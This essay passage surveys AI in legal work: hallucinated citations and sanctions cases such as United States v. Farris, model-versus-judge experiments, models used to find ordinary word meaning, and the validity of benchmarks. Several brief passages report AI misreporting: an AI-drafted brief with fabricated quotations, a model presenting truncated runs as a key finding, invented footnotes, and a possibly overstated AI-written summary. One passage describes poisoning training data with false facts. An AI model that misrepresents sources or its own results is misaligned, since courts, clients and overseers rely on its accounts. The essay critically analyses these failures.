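Other models can do some of this checking. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of recent New York decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly, although the researchers had also used it to help build the test. The seven models together accepted 4% of the claims that a decision contradicted but 15% of those that it didn't address. Models also had trouble with missing facts in leases and trial reports.

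The checkers that Liu and colleagues tested had to find the decisions themselves, and they did worse. The checker using GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors that the researchers had planted in excerpts from briefs, including 95% of false quotations and 83% of misdescribed cases, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. A law firm might prefer the GPT-5 checker, because a missed error can end a lawyer's career and a false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out.

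### What a search can fix

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as the cure for hallucination. Retrieval should work well against invented cases, because a model with real decisions in its context window can copy their names and numbers instead of making them up.

Retrieval does much less to stop the model from misdescribing a case. The search picks out text that resembles the question, and an overruled decision may resemble the question as closely as the decision that overruled it. The model must then distinguish what the court decided from what the losing side argued or a dissenting judge would have preferred. Among the contradicted claims in Demir and Canbaz's test, models had the most trouble with those that attributed a majority's ruling to a dissent, or the reverse.

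In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put over 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant legal research companies, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. For example, when asked about abortion law, LexisNexis's tool applied the "undue burden" standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tools tested were 2024 versions, so these percentages are out of date.

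Newer tests give a range of accuracy figures. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI 64%, and a research tool called STARA 83%. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Government lawyers had spent over six months compiling the answer key, but when the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors, they found that the lawyers had missed many provisions. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. The researchers did not recheck the commercial tools' errors as thoroughly, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Some of the researchers had also helped to develop STARA.

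Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems and tested them on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The worst systems used a small, old model, but the search method also mattered. When GPT-5 wrote the answers on data protection, changing the search method raised the share of faulty answers from 20% to 36%.

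Lawyers working without AI make mistakes too. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians marked answers to 200 research questions without knowing who had written them. Four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and a group of practising lawyers scored 69%. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and companies could withdraw their products before publication, so the products tested may be better than average. The score also combines accuracy with the quality of the sources and presentation, which makes it hard to compare with the error rates above.

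### United States v. Farris

A criminal appeal from Kentucky contained false quotations and misdescribed cases, but the cases it cited were real. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, and he appealed against the trial judge's decision to increase the sentencing calculation because he had played a leading role. The court had appointed his lawyer, Steven Howe, at public expense. Howe had practised for 40 years without being disciplined.

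According to the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a member of Howe's staff uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel, an AI product within Westlaw, which drafted the main brief for the appeal. Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft, and he repeated the process for the reply brief. The appeal judges became suspicious when they saw that the file he had submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results", and they checked the citations.

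| What the main brief claimed | What the judges found |
|---|---|
| The official commentary on the sentencing guidelines states that mere presence or knowledge does not make someone a participant. | The quoted sentence is not in the commentary. |
| In United States v. Washington, the court reversed an increase on similar facts. | The quotation is not in the decision, and the court had upheld the increase. |
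| In United States v. Anthony, the court removed an increase because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone. | The quotation is not in the decision. The court had ruled on a narrow point about counting, and the defendant had conceded being a director and supervisor. |

A program that checked only whether the authorities existed would have passed the brief. Searching for the three quotations would have exposed the problem in minutes, and reading Washington would have shown Howe that the case helped the prosecution.

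The judges ordered Howe to explain himself. He admitted that he had not adequately reviewed and verified the draft, and said that he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel and had never used it this way for an appeal. On 3 April 2026 the court held that lawyers' duties of competence and candour require them to verify every citation and proposition they submit, whatever tools they use. Howe could not leave supervision of the AI's work to his staff, and it was no defence that the cases were real or that a trusted company had supplied the software.

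The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. It credited him for answering promptly and honestly. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

### What a signature promises

Existing rules were enough for the court to hold Howe responsible. By signing a filing in a federal civil case, a lawyer has long certified that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after reasonable inquiry. A month before Farris, in Whiting v. City of Athens, the same appeal court fined two lawyers $15,000 each over briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements. According to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*, the judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified".

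Some states have now made this duty explicit. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration* (2026), anyone who signs a court document represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Courts may punish a breach with sanctions that, according to the ABA Journal, include reprimands, dismissal of the case and payment of lawyers' fees. The rule clearly covers invented cases, but it is less clear whether a real case with the right page number is "accurately cited" when the brief gives it the opposite meaning, as Howe's did with Washington.

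Florida's rule replaces a patchwork of local orders, many of which required people to disclose their use of AI. Replacing them seems sensible. Joe Patrice, an editor at the legal website Above the Law, predicts in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that labels disclosing AI use will soon be useless, because AI will be part of nearly all the software lawyers use.

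Florida's lawyers were already responsible for what they signed, as LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026) points out, so the rule may matter more to people who represent themselves. They are less likely to know that a model can invent a case, and they often can't afford a commercial database. Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to all case law, and note that a Canadian tribunal expects people to check citations with a simple search of CanLII, a free national collection. But access alone won't be enough, since Canada has the second-highest number of cases in Charlotin's database, with 173, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

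Penalties have become heavier since Mata. In March 2026, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours* describes a New York case in which the client lost outright because the lawyer kept filing false citations. The penalties may have prevented some cases, but the database has kept growing, so they haven't solved the problem.

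A named person was already responsible for each of these filings, but the errors still reached a judge. In Kansas, three lawyers signed AI-assisted documents without checking them, so the extra signatures added no protection. In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the new version without reading it. It contained seven false or misrepresented quotations. It is a separate question whether people who do read a model's work catch its errors.

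In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, also issued rulings with errors from AI output they had not verified.

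## Language models in the place of judges

The two judges whose rulings contained AI errors are not the only ones who use it. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner and mentions surveys in which most federal judges report using AI tools in some way. Using AI to find a precedent or tidy a draft is still very different from having it decide a case.

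Posner and Shivam Saran, also at Chicago, tested whether a model could do that part of the job. They gave language models two cases that real judges had already decided in experiments, so that they could compare the results. The models followed the law more closely than the judges did, but people disagreed about whether that makes a better judge long before AI.

### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide a simulated appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They were repeating an experiment on 31 American federal judges that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had published in 2016. The case came in four versions, combining a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower-court decision that either agreed with precedent or went against it.

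The defendant's personal appeal was legally irrelevant, so someone who decided purely by the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the appeal. GPT-4o and the law students who had taken the same test did this. But the defendant's portrayal influenced the judges, and precedent had less effect. Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each of the four versions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Posner's lecture described the influence of sympathy as marginal.

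Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it to take sympathy into account. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a blog post about the study, describes this formalism (deciding by legal rules alone) as deeply embedded in the model's architecture. The experiment can't show that, because the failure of a few prompts doesn't reveal why a model behaves as it does. Later researchers also had some success with similar prompts. Claude wrote the post and the two researchers lightly edited it, so this may be another instance of a model overstating the findings of a study it was summarising.

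### Kansas or Nebraska?

The second experiment concerned a car accident. Suppose two people from Nebraska collide in Kansas, and one sues the other in a third state. The court must first decide which state's law to apply, and a lot of money may depend on it if one state caps damages and the other doesn't.

Courts in Wyoming use a rule that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The judge only has to find out where the cars were. Courts in South Dakota use a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judge has to weigh several connections, including the place of the accident and the parties' homes. If both parties live in the same state and are arguing about compensation, the standard will usually favour that state's law.

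Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave a case of this kind to 61 federal judges. They varied where the court sat, where the accident happened, and which party was more sympathetic. Leaving sympathy aside, there were four situations:

| Court sits in | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law that should apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
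| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to newer models. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct outcome every time, although some other models made errors. The judges had reached that outcome 52% of the time. In its account of the lecture, the University of Chicago wrote that the judges "occasionally" made mistakes, which understates a 48% error rate.

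A score of 52% could come from consistent habits rather than guessing, even with only two possible answers. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in both Wyoming rows of the table and wrong in both South Dakota rows, and score 50%. A judge who always chose the law without the cap, so that the injured person was fully compensated, would also score 50%. There is some evidence of both habits. Spamann and Klerman found that judges who were supposed to use the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident instead. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann also reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap, although they had 50 minutes to work on the case.

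It is less clear how much better the judges did with a rule than with a standard. According to an abstract of the published article, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. If the two groups were about equal in size, an overall figure of 52% would mean about 27% in South Dakota. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, yet Posner and Saran say the difference was not statistically significant. The two pairs of researchers may have counted differently.

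Sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges this time, so the two experiments together don't support the simple conclusion that sympathy sways judges while the model applies the law strictly. GPT-5's perfect score comes from only eight versions of one accident. It shows that the model can apply two well-known legal tests to clear facts. The experiment didn't test what the model would do if witnesses disagreed about the crash, or if the state's courts had never settled which test to use.

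### Does following the rule make a better judge?

Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but noted that a judge who applies a standard may be using discretion that the standard allows. They wrote in the 2025 paper that the model followed the law more accurately than the judges, which leaves open whether it was a better or worse judge.

They lean towards thinking that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, for two reasons. The first is that it decided much as the students did, and few people think that students judge better than professionals. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, found this argument very funny, but it is weak. If medical students washed their hands more often than senior surgeons, we wouldn't conclude that washing hands makes surgery worse. Students lack many things that a judge needs, and respect for precedent may not be what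 holds them back.

The other, better reason is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Suppose a council pays flood grants to households that apply by 31 March, and a woman who was in hospital all March because of the flood applies on 2 April. Refusing her would follow the rule but serve none of the council's purposes in setting a deadline. Most of us would probably think better of a judge who found a way to pay her. People who write rules can't foresee every case, and courts have long had some power to correct for this, which lawyers call equity.

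But the judges in the experiments may not have been doing anything like this. The woman's stay in hospital is a reason not to apply the deadline to her, whereas her being charming would not be. In the war crimes case, the judges were moved by something closer to charm. In the accident case, they may have thought that injured people deserve full compensation, but the legislators who passed the cap presumably knew that it would leave some people with less. A judge who openly disagrees with a cap gives an appeal court something to review, unlike one who quietly picks the other state's law. The experiments show that judges depart from the law, but not that they were wise to do so.

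The case for consistency is also strong. Two people with the same injuries from the same kind of crash should not receive different amounts because their cases went to different judges. If the amount could depend on the judge, their lawyers can't tell them whether to settle. People are also inconsistent for reasons that are hard to defend. Andy Wills, who has tested models for the same weakness, notes that the order in which evidence appears can sway even professional judges.

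In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country in which people write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Citizens can describe what they plan to do, and the model will tell them exactly how it would rule. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law rather than lawmakers' unstated intentions, have to welcome this because predictability is their only real aim.

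The thought experiment assumes that the system works perfectly, which removes most of the difficulty. Even so, an answer given in advance is only reliable if the description it is based on is accurate. A shopkeeper who tells Judge.AI that she will put up a sign about a wet floor may learn that this is enough. If a customer slips and says there was no sign, someone still has to decide whom to believe. Textualists can also appeal to another aim, that courts should apply what the elected legislature enacted. A machine that misread a statute in the same way every time would be predictable, but it would not achieve that aim.

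Such a misreading would also be hard to notice. When one judge misreads a statute, another may read it correctly, and the conflict gives a higher court a reason to step in. If every court used the same model, the mistake would recur in every case, with no conflicting rulings to draw attention to it.

### Law or justice on request

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how models handle a conflict between a rule and a fair result. In six experiments, they collected about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and with legal professionals, including judges.

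Unlike people, the models did not balance law and justice. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by what was just, they disregarded the legal rules. Applied to the flood grants, the first instruction would probably deny the woman in hospital her money, and the second might leave the council without a deadline.

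Having to give reasons or seeing precedents affected people's decisions but made little difference to the models'. The finding on precedent seems to conflict with the war crimes experiment, in which precedent strongly affected GPT-4o. Perhaps the rules in the short cases were already clear, so a precedent added nothing, whereas the precedent in the appeal clarified the law. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist, though still far more rigid than people. All three models are now well behind the best, so the study is worth repeating on newer ones.

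If one sentence in the prompt can switch a model from following the law to seeking justice, whoever writes that sentence makes a decision that judges now make case by case. The writer can also choose the model's legal philosophy. When researchers had Claude and ChatGPT decide the Supreme Court's cases on abortion and affirmative action, both models kept to the existing precedents by default. When told to be originalists, who read the Constitution according to its original public meaning, both voted to overrule them. Both models also reversed their decisions in every case when the researchers gave them standard counterarguments. A model may therefore be very consistent only until lawyers argue with it.

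### Is a trampoline landscaping?

A more modest proposal is to let models help with single words. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024), a federal appeal court had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots the question and found their answers helpful. The court decided the case on other grounds, but he described the exercise in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He concluded cautiously that it "no longer strikes me as ridiculous" to think that a model might be useful for working out the everyday meanings of words.

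Courts usually give the words of contracts and statutes their ordinary meaning, which judges have traditionally looked for in dictionaries and their own sense of the language. A dictionary definition may not cover the specific thing in dispute, such as a trampoline, and a judge can choose whichever dictionary has the most convenient definition. Language models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so they may reflect how people use a word better than one judge's intuition does. They can also answer the exact question quickly and cheaply, while a proper survey takes time and money.

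In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Choi asked language models and people about disputed categories, such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three leading models of 2025 differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points, while a typical person differed from it by 21 to 23. Asking one of these models what people think was therefore about as informative as asking one person.

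A court that asked 100 people would do much better, however. If their individual deviations are independent, averaging divides the typical deviation by the square root of the number of people:

22 / √100 = 2.2 percentage points

Asking 100 models would not bring the same improvement, because models agree with one another much more than people do. *Generative Gap Filling* found this agreement across different companies' models and differently worded prompts, and treats it as encouraging. But averaging the models' answers can't remove an error they share, just as voting on puzzle moves couldn't.

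*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models and three people graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models agreed with one another more than the people did about how comprehensive the reasoning was, scoring 0.41 against the people's 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model's grades correlated weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. The study fairly concludes that the models shared a pattern of their own that did not match human judgement, but the people agreed so little that their consensus was a poor standard for assessing the models. By a rough calculation, even a perfect grader's scores would have correlated with it at only about 0.5.

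The wording of a prompt can matter more than these results suggest. Vanderbilt Law School describes a study of whether models would favour breaking a contract. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 favour a breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often. GPT-5's result did not change, because it was already at the top of the scale. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case could each find a model and a prompt that supported their position.

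A judge could cherry-pick a model's answers without meaning to. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the hope that models will make interpretation more objective, and argue that using them shows how many discretionary choices go into finding an ordinary meaning. Someone has to choose the model, phrase the question and interpret the answers. A judge could prevent cherry-picking by fixing the models and prompts before seeing any output and then publishing everything, but readers still wouldn't know whose language the models had learned.

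Developers generally don't disclose what is in the training data, and other people may have tampered with it. At a discussion reported by Harvard Law School, the researcher Carissa Chen cited work at Google showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model by spending $60 on expired web domains, or by editing Wikipedia in Slovak. Anyone is unlikely to do this for a dispute over one trampoline, but an insurer with the same clause in half a million policies would have more of a motive. Chen ran her own test with 800,000 queries and concluded that models do not pass as an ordinary reader because too much in their design is random or arbitrary.

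Perfect evidence of how people use a word would still not settle the case. Suppose that 60% of people would call installing a trampoline landscaping. The policy doesn't specify what percentage is enough. Courts often read unclear wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, so the policyholder might win with 60%, and perhaps with 40% too. In a criminal statute, real doubt about a word tends to favour the defendant. These principles are about who should lose when the language is unclear, and data on how people use "landscaping" can't reveal them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), which opposes handing legal interpretation to models, opens with a remark attributed to the physicist Wolfgang Pauli about an idea that was "not even wrong". That is too harsh on Newsom, who wanted one more piece of evidence to set beside the dictionaries, which have the same limitation.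 It would be fair to say of a court that treated the chatbot's answer as the ruling.

### Would a more accurate model be enough?

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges soon, and in his lecture he described three obstacles. Models can't reliably explain their decisions, judges belong to a complex set of institutions, and the official account of how judges decide differs from how they actually decide. None of these obstacles concerns accuracy, so better models might not remove them.

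The experiments with hints support Posner's doubts about models' explanations. But Posner also argues that judges' published reasons, the official story, aren't their real ones, so people have the same defect. Models have an advantage here, because anyone with access can run them again with one fact changed, whereas a judge can't decide the same case afresh with a more likeable defendant. Posner and Saran used this method to find that sympathy made no difference to GPT-4o.

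Posner also argues that models learn law from written opinions, which give the official explanation for a decision and leave out the motives and pressures behind it. Greater accuracy in applying the law may not overcome this. GPT-5 found the legally required outcome every time, which made it a poor guide to what the 61 judges would do. A model trained instead on the outcomes of past cases might learn the unwritten part of judging, along with any prejudice that affected those outcomes.

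A model's accuracy matters least to the institutional questions. Judges answer to higher courts and are chosen through a process the public can at least see. If a model replaced them, someone would have to choose it and decide when to update it. That person would need to be independent of the government, which is a party to many cases, and of the developer, which might be a party to some. Such arrangements could exist one day, but improving the model would not create them.

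Using AI to decide disputes is easier in private arbitration than in court, since both sides agree in advance to accept a decision from someone who isn't a judge. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI-driven platform, and Posner thinks AI may take hold in arbitration before it does in the courts. The two sides' consent gives such a decision some authority, at least where they had a real choice about signing the agreement.

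In a public court, people have to accept decisions they never agreed to, so it matters who appears to be deciding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports an appeal court's response to a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI in his work on an election case. The appeal court was not sure he meant the case under appeal, but it quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that federal judges outsource their judgment.

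*AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) examines an arrangement in which a model helps write the judgment while a human judge keeps ultimate control and responsibility. Posner expects judges to adopt similar arrangements quietly and not always admit it. Secrecy would be the worst approach, because people who discover the practice later will reasonably wonder what else the judge left to the model. If the practice is sound, judges can defend it openly, as Newsom did.

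Posner wants a human to decide close calls: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A more accurate model wouldn't change this, because when the law supports either answer, there is no single correct one to find. If we only needed a fair toss, a coin would be better than a model or a judge. But a judge has the authority to choose, can be criticised for the choice and may have to defend it the next time the question comes up.

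This preference assumes that we can tell which cases are close. Disagreement among human judges is a fairly good sign that a case is close. But Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions vary far less than people's, so a model might give the same answer a thousand times to a question that would divide judges evenly. A court that let a model handle the routine cases and called in a judge only when the model's answers varied could miss many of the cases Posner wants a human to decide.

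## Benchmark scores and real work

Most claims about what language models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose a council wants a model to answer letters about its flood grants and learns that the model scored 95% on 200 multiple-choice questions about public benefits. That score is only indirect evidence of how many letters the model would answer properly.

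### From the score to the job

Luck is the least of the council's worries. If the 200 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 1.5 percentage points

so the model would probably get between 92% and 98% of the whole pool right. But the formula can't tell the council whether the pool resembles its post. The questions give every relevant fact and offer four answers, one of which is right. A real letter may leave out the date of the flood, or complain about a neighbour's grant when the writer really wants to know how to appeal.

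Contamination can make the score misleading even for the questions' own subject, because a model that saw them in training may do worse on new ones. Researchers can check for this with a fresh version of the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI did so with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and that models know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. It also won 35% at the hardest level of a sequel that came out in 2026, so it can't have relied entirely on knowing the first game. (The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model played better.)

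A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. It can then no longer show which of them is better, and mistakes in the answer key start to matter. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 97%, and a model that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key. Such mistakes are not rare. Epoch looked at eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information about the other four.

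The format of the questions is harder to fix than either of these. Developers want to run a benchmark often and cheaply, so they need tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that this confines them to tidy tasks with definite endings. Even GDPval, for which OpenAI had hundreds of experts write realistic tasks from many occupations, seems to have this defect. GPT-5.2 matched the experts soon after the benchmark was released, yet the effect of AI on the economy remained small, though this may be partly because firms take time to adopt anything new. Naam makes a similar complaint about METR's time horizons. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

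Low scores are no easier to interpret than high ones. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering eleven valuable fields, from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12%. Test writers choose how hard to make a test, so the same model may score 12% on one and 98% on another.

### Changing the questions

A researcher who suspects that models recognise the questions can alter them and check whether the score changes. One way is to replace the right option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers". If the question is which planet is the largest, and the options are Mars, Venus, Saturn and "none of the other answers", a model can't just pick the familiar word "Jupiter" and has to reject the three planets listed.

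Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) did this in *None of the Others*, using a well-known public benchmark and a private set of university entrance questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on the public questions and 50% on the private ones, with falls ranging from 10% to 93% across models. The model with the highest original score did not have the smallest fall. Models are unlikely to have memorised the private questions, so memory of particular questions probably explains only a small part of the fall. Some of the fall may come from assuming that "none of the above" is usually filler, a habit that also helps human candidates. The altered question is also harder for anyone who knows the right answer but isn't sure that the others are wrong.

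Nezhurina and colleagues (2024) avoid that difficulty in *Alice in Wonderland* by changing only the numbers in a simple problem. In a typical version, Alice has three brothers and six sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Anyone who sees this can solve the problem with any numbers. The models' success rates varied widely as the numbers changed, and the models often gave confident explanations for wrong answers.

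*GSM-Symbolic*, another 2024 experiment, came from a group at Apple that included some of the researchers who later ran the puzzle experiments. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and varied the names and numbers, which lowered most models' scores. Adding an irrelevant clause that sounded relevant, such as a remark that some of the fruit in a problem was rather small, lowered scores by up to 65%.

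These experiments used models that are now obsolete, and the best models of December 2026 would be unlikely to get the question about Alice's sisters wrong. The method is still useful because it tests the inference that a user wants to make. The council could take ten letters that a model answered well, change the dates and amounts, and see whether the answers change when they should and otherwise stay the same.

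### A survey of failures

Song and colleagues collected hundreds of findings like these and sorted them in two ways. The first is by the kind of reasoning: formal, informal or embodied (about physical objects and movement). They also classify each failure by how it shows itself:

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | It comes from how models are built and trained, and affects many kinds of task | Earlier information interferes with recall of a later update |
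| Application-specific | The model is weak in one area where people expect it to be competent | It can't reliably predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do |
| Robustness | The answers look adequate but change when the question changes slightly | It makes a different moral judgement when the question is in another language |

The categories overlap, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a fundamental weakness often shows up as an answer that changes with the wording. In anchoring, for example, a model's later estimates shift towards a figure given early in the prompt, so the same facts in a different order can produce a different estimate. The survey traces such biases to three sources: models learn them from human writing, the design of the models makes the order of the text matter, and training on people's ratings rewards answers that share the raters' biases.

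It is unclear from the survey which of these failures remain in newer models, since much of its evidence concerns models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini. Interference from earlier information has probably shrunk a great deal, because GPT-6 Astra scores nearly perfectly at picking one reply out of a very long conversation full of similar ones. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick argues that the remaining gaps are no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Mollick asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard with a few lit keys into a games console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard and produced six working games at the first attempt.

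Inconsistency has been a more persistent problem. Mercor (2026), which makes tests of professional work, ran each task four times. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model but solved only 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. On some tasks, a model sorted out a confusing set of messages in one run but didn't look for the information it needed in another. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet analysis test on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

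Human judgement may also still be needed to work out what someone wants. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user asked for. Zvi bases this on users' impressions, and notes that some users like the model. The report matches what Epoch found when it gave the same model work to do.

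### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games on a grid of coloured squares, designed to resist memorisation. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to harder levels. People can do this, and the scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number that people took. A model can therefore get a low score by taking too many actions as well as by failing outright.

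In May 2026 the best models scored under 1%. By early September GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, and OpenAI reports that it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) says that the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, confirmed the 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful harness (the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools). With the benchmark's standard harness, Astra scored 63%.

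Both figures are a huge advance on less than 1%, and even the lower one was above the score of every other publicly available model at the time. But they differ by 37 points even though the same model played the same games, so a score measures a model and its software together. MindStudio, a software company, explains that the more powerful harness preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Preserving it seems fair if the products people use do the same. OpenAI was less fair in putting 99.9% in a chart beside older models that had played under worse conditions.

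The result is good evidence that Astra can discover the rules of an unfamiliar small world by acting in it, which the octopus on the cable could not do. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team called it a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it doesn't prove general intelligence. The games give clear feedback and have a definite end, unlike the work of a flood-grant office, where an applicant who receives a bad letter may simply give up.

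### Epoch's own work

Epoch's staff tested models more directly by giving them jobs the staff do themselves. In February 2026 the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks from his recent work, and the models failed all of them. Claude Code's copy of an interactive economic model looked impressive but made the wrong predictions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small faults that, after sending it about forty comments over two rounds, Ho preferred to start again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied another article to a publishing site but invented the footnotes.

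Epoch then made this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart report that, for the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and designing research. Each model received roughly the background that a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. People marked the work against a list of requirements that Epoch would apply to its own staff. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

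Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

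In one of their examples, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran and the figures were presumably accurate, but GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted them, and a marker who checked only the code and the arithmetic would have missed the mistake. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of much the same mistake in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

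Fable 5.1 failed differently on a graphic. It received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information, where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a pattern from examples or deciding what mattered.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

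A good colleague would have caught most of the faults by looking again. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Asking them to revise would not necessarily have helped, because they also preferred their own output to better work by people. A person who draws a crowded chart usually notices and takes something out, but to do the same, a model would need to recognise that the second version was better.

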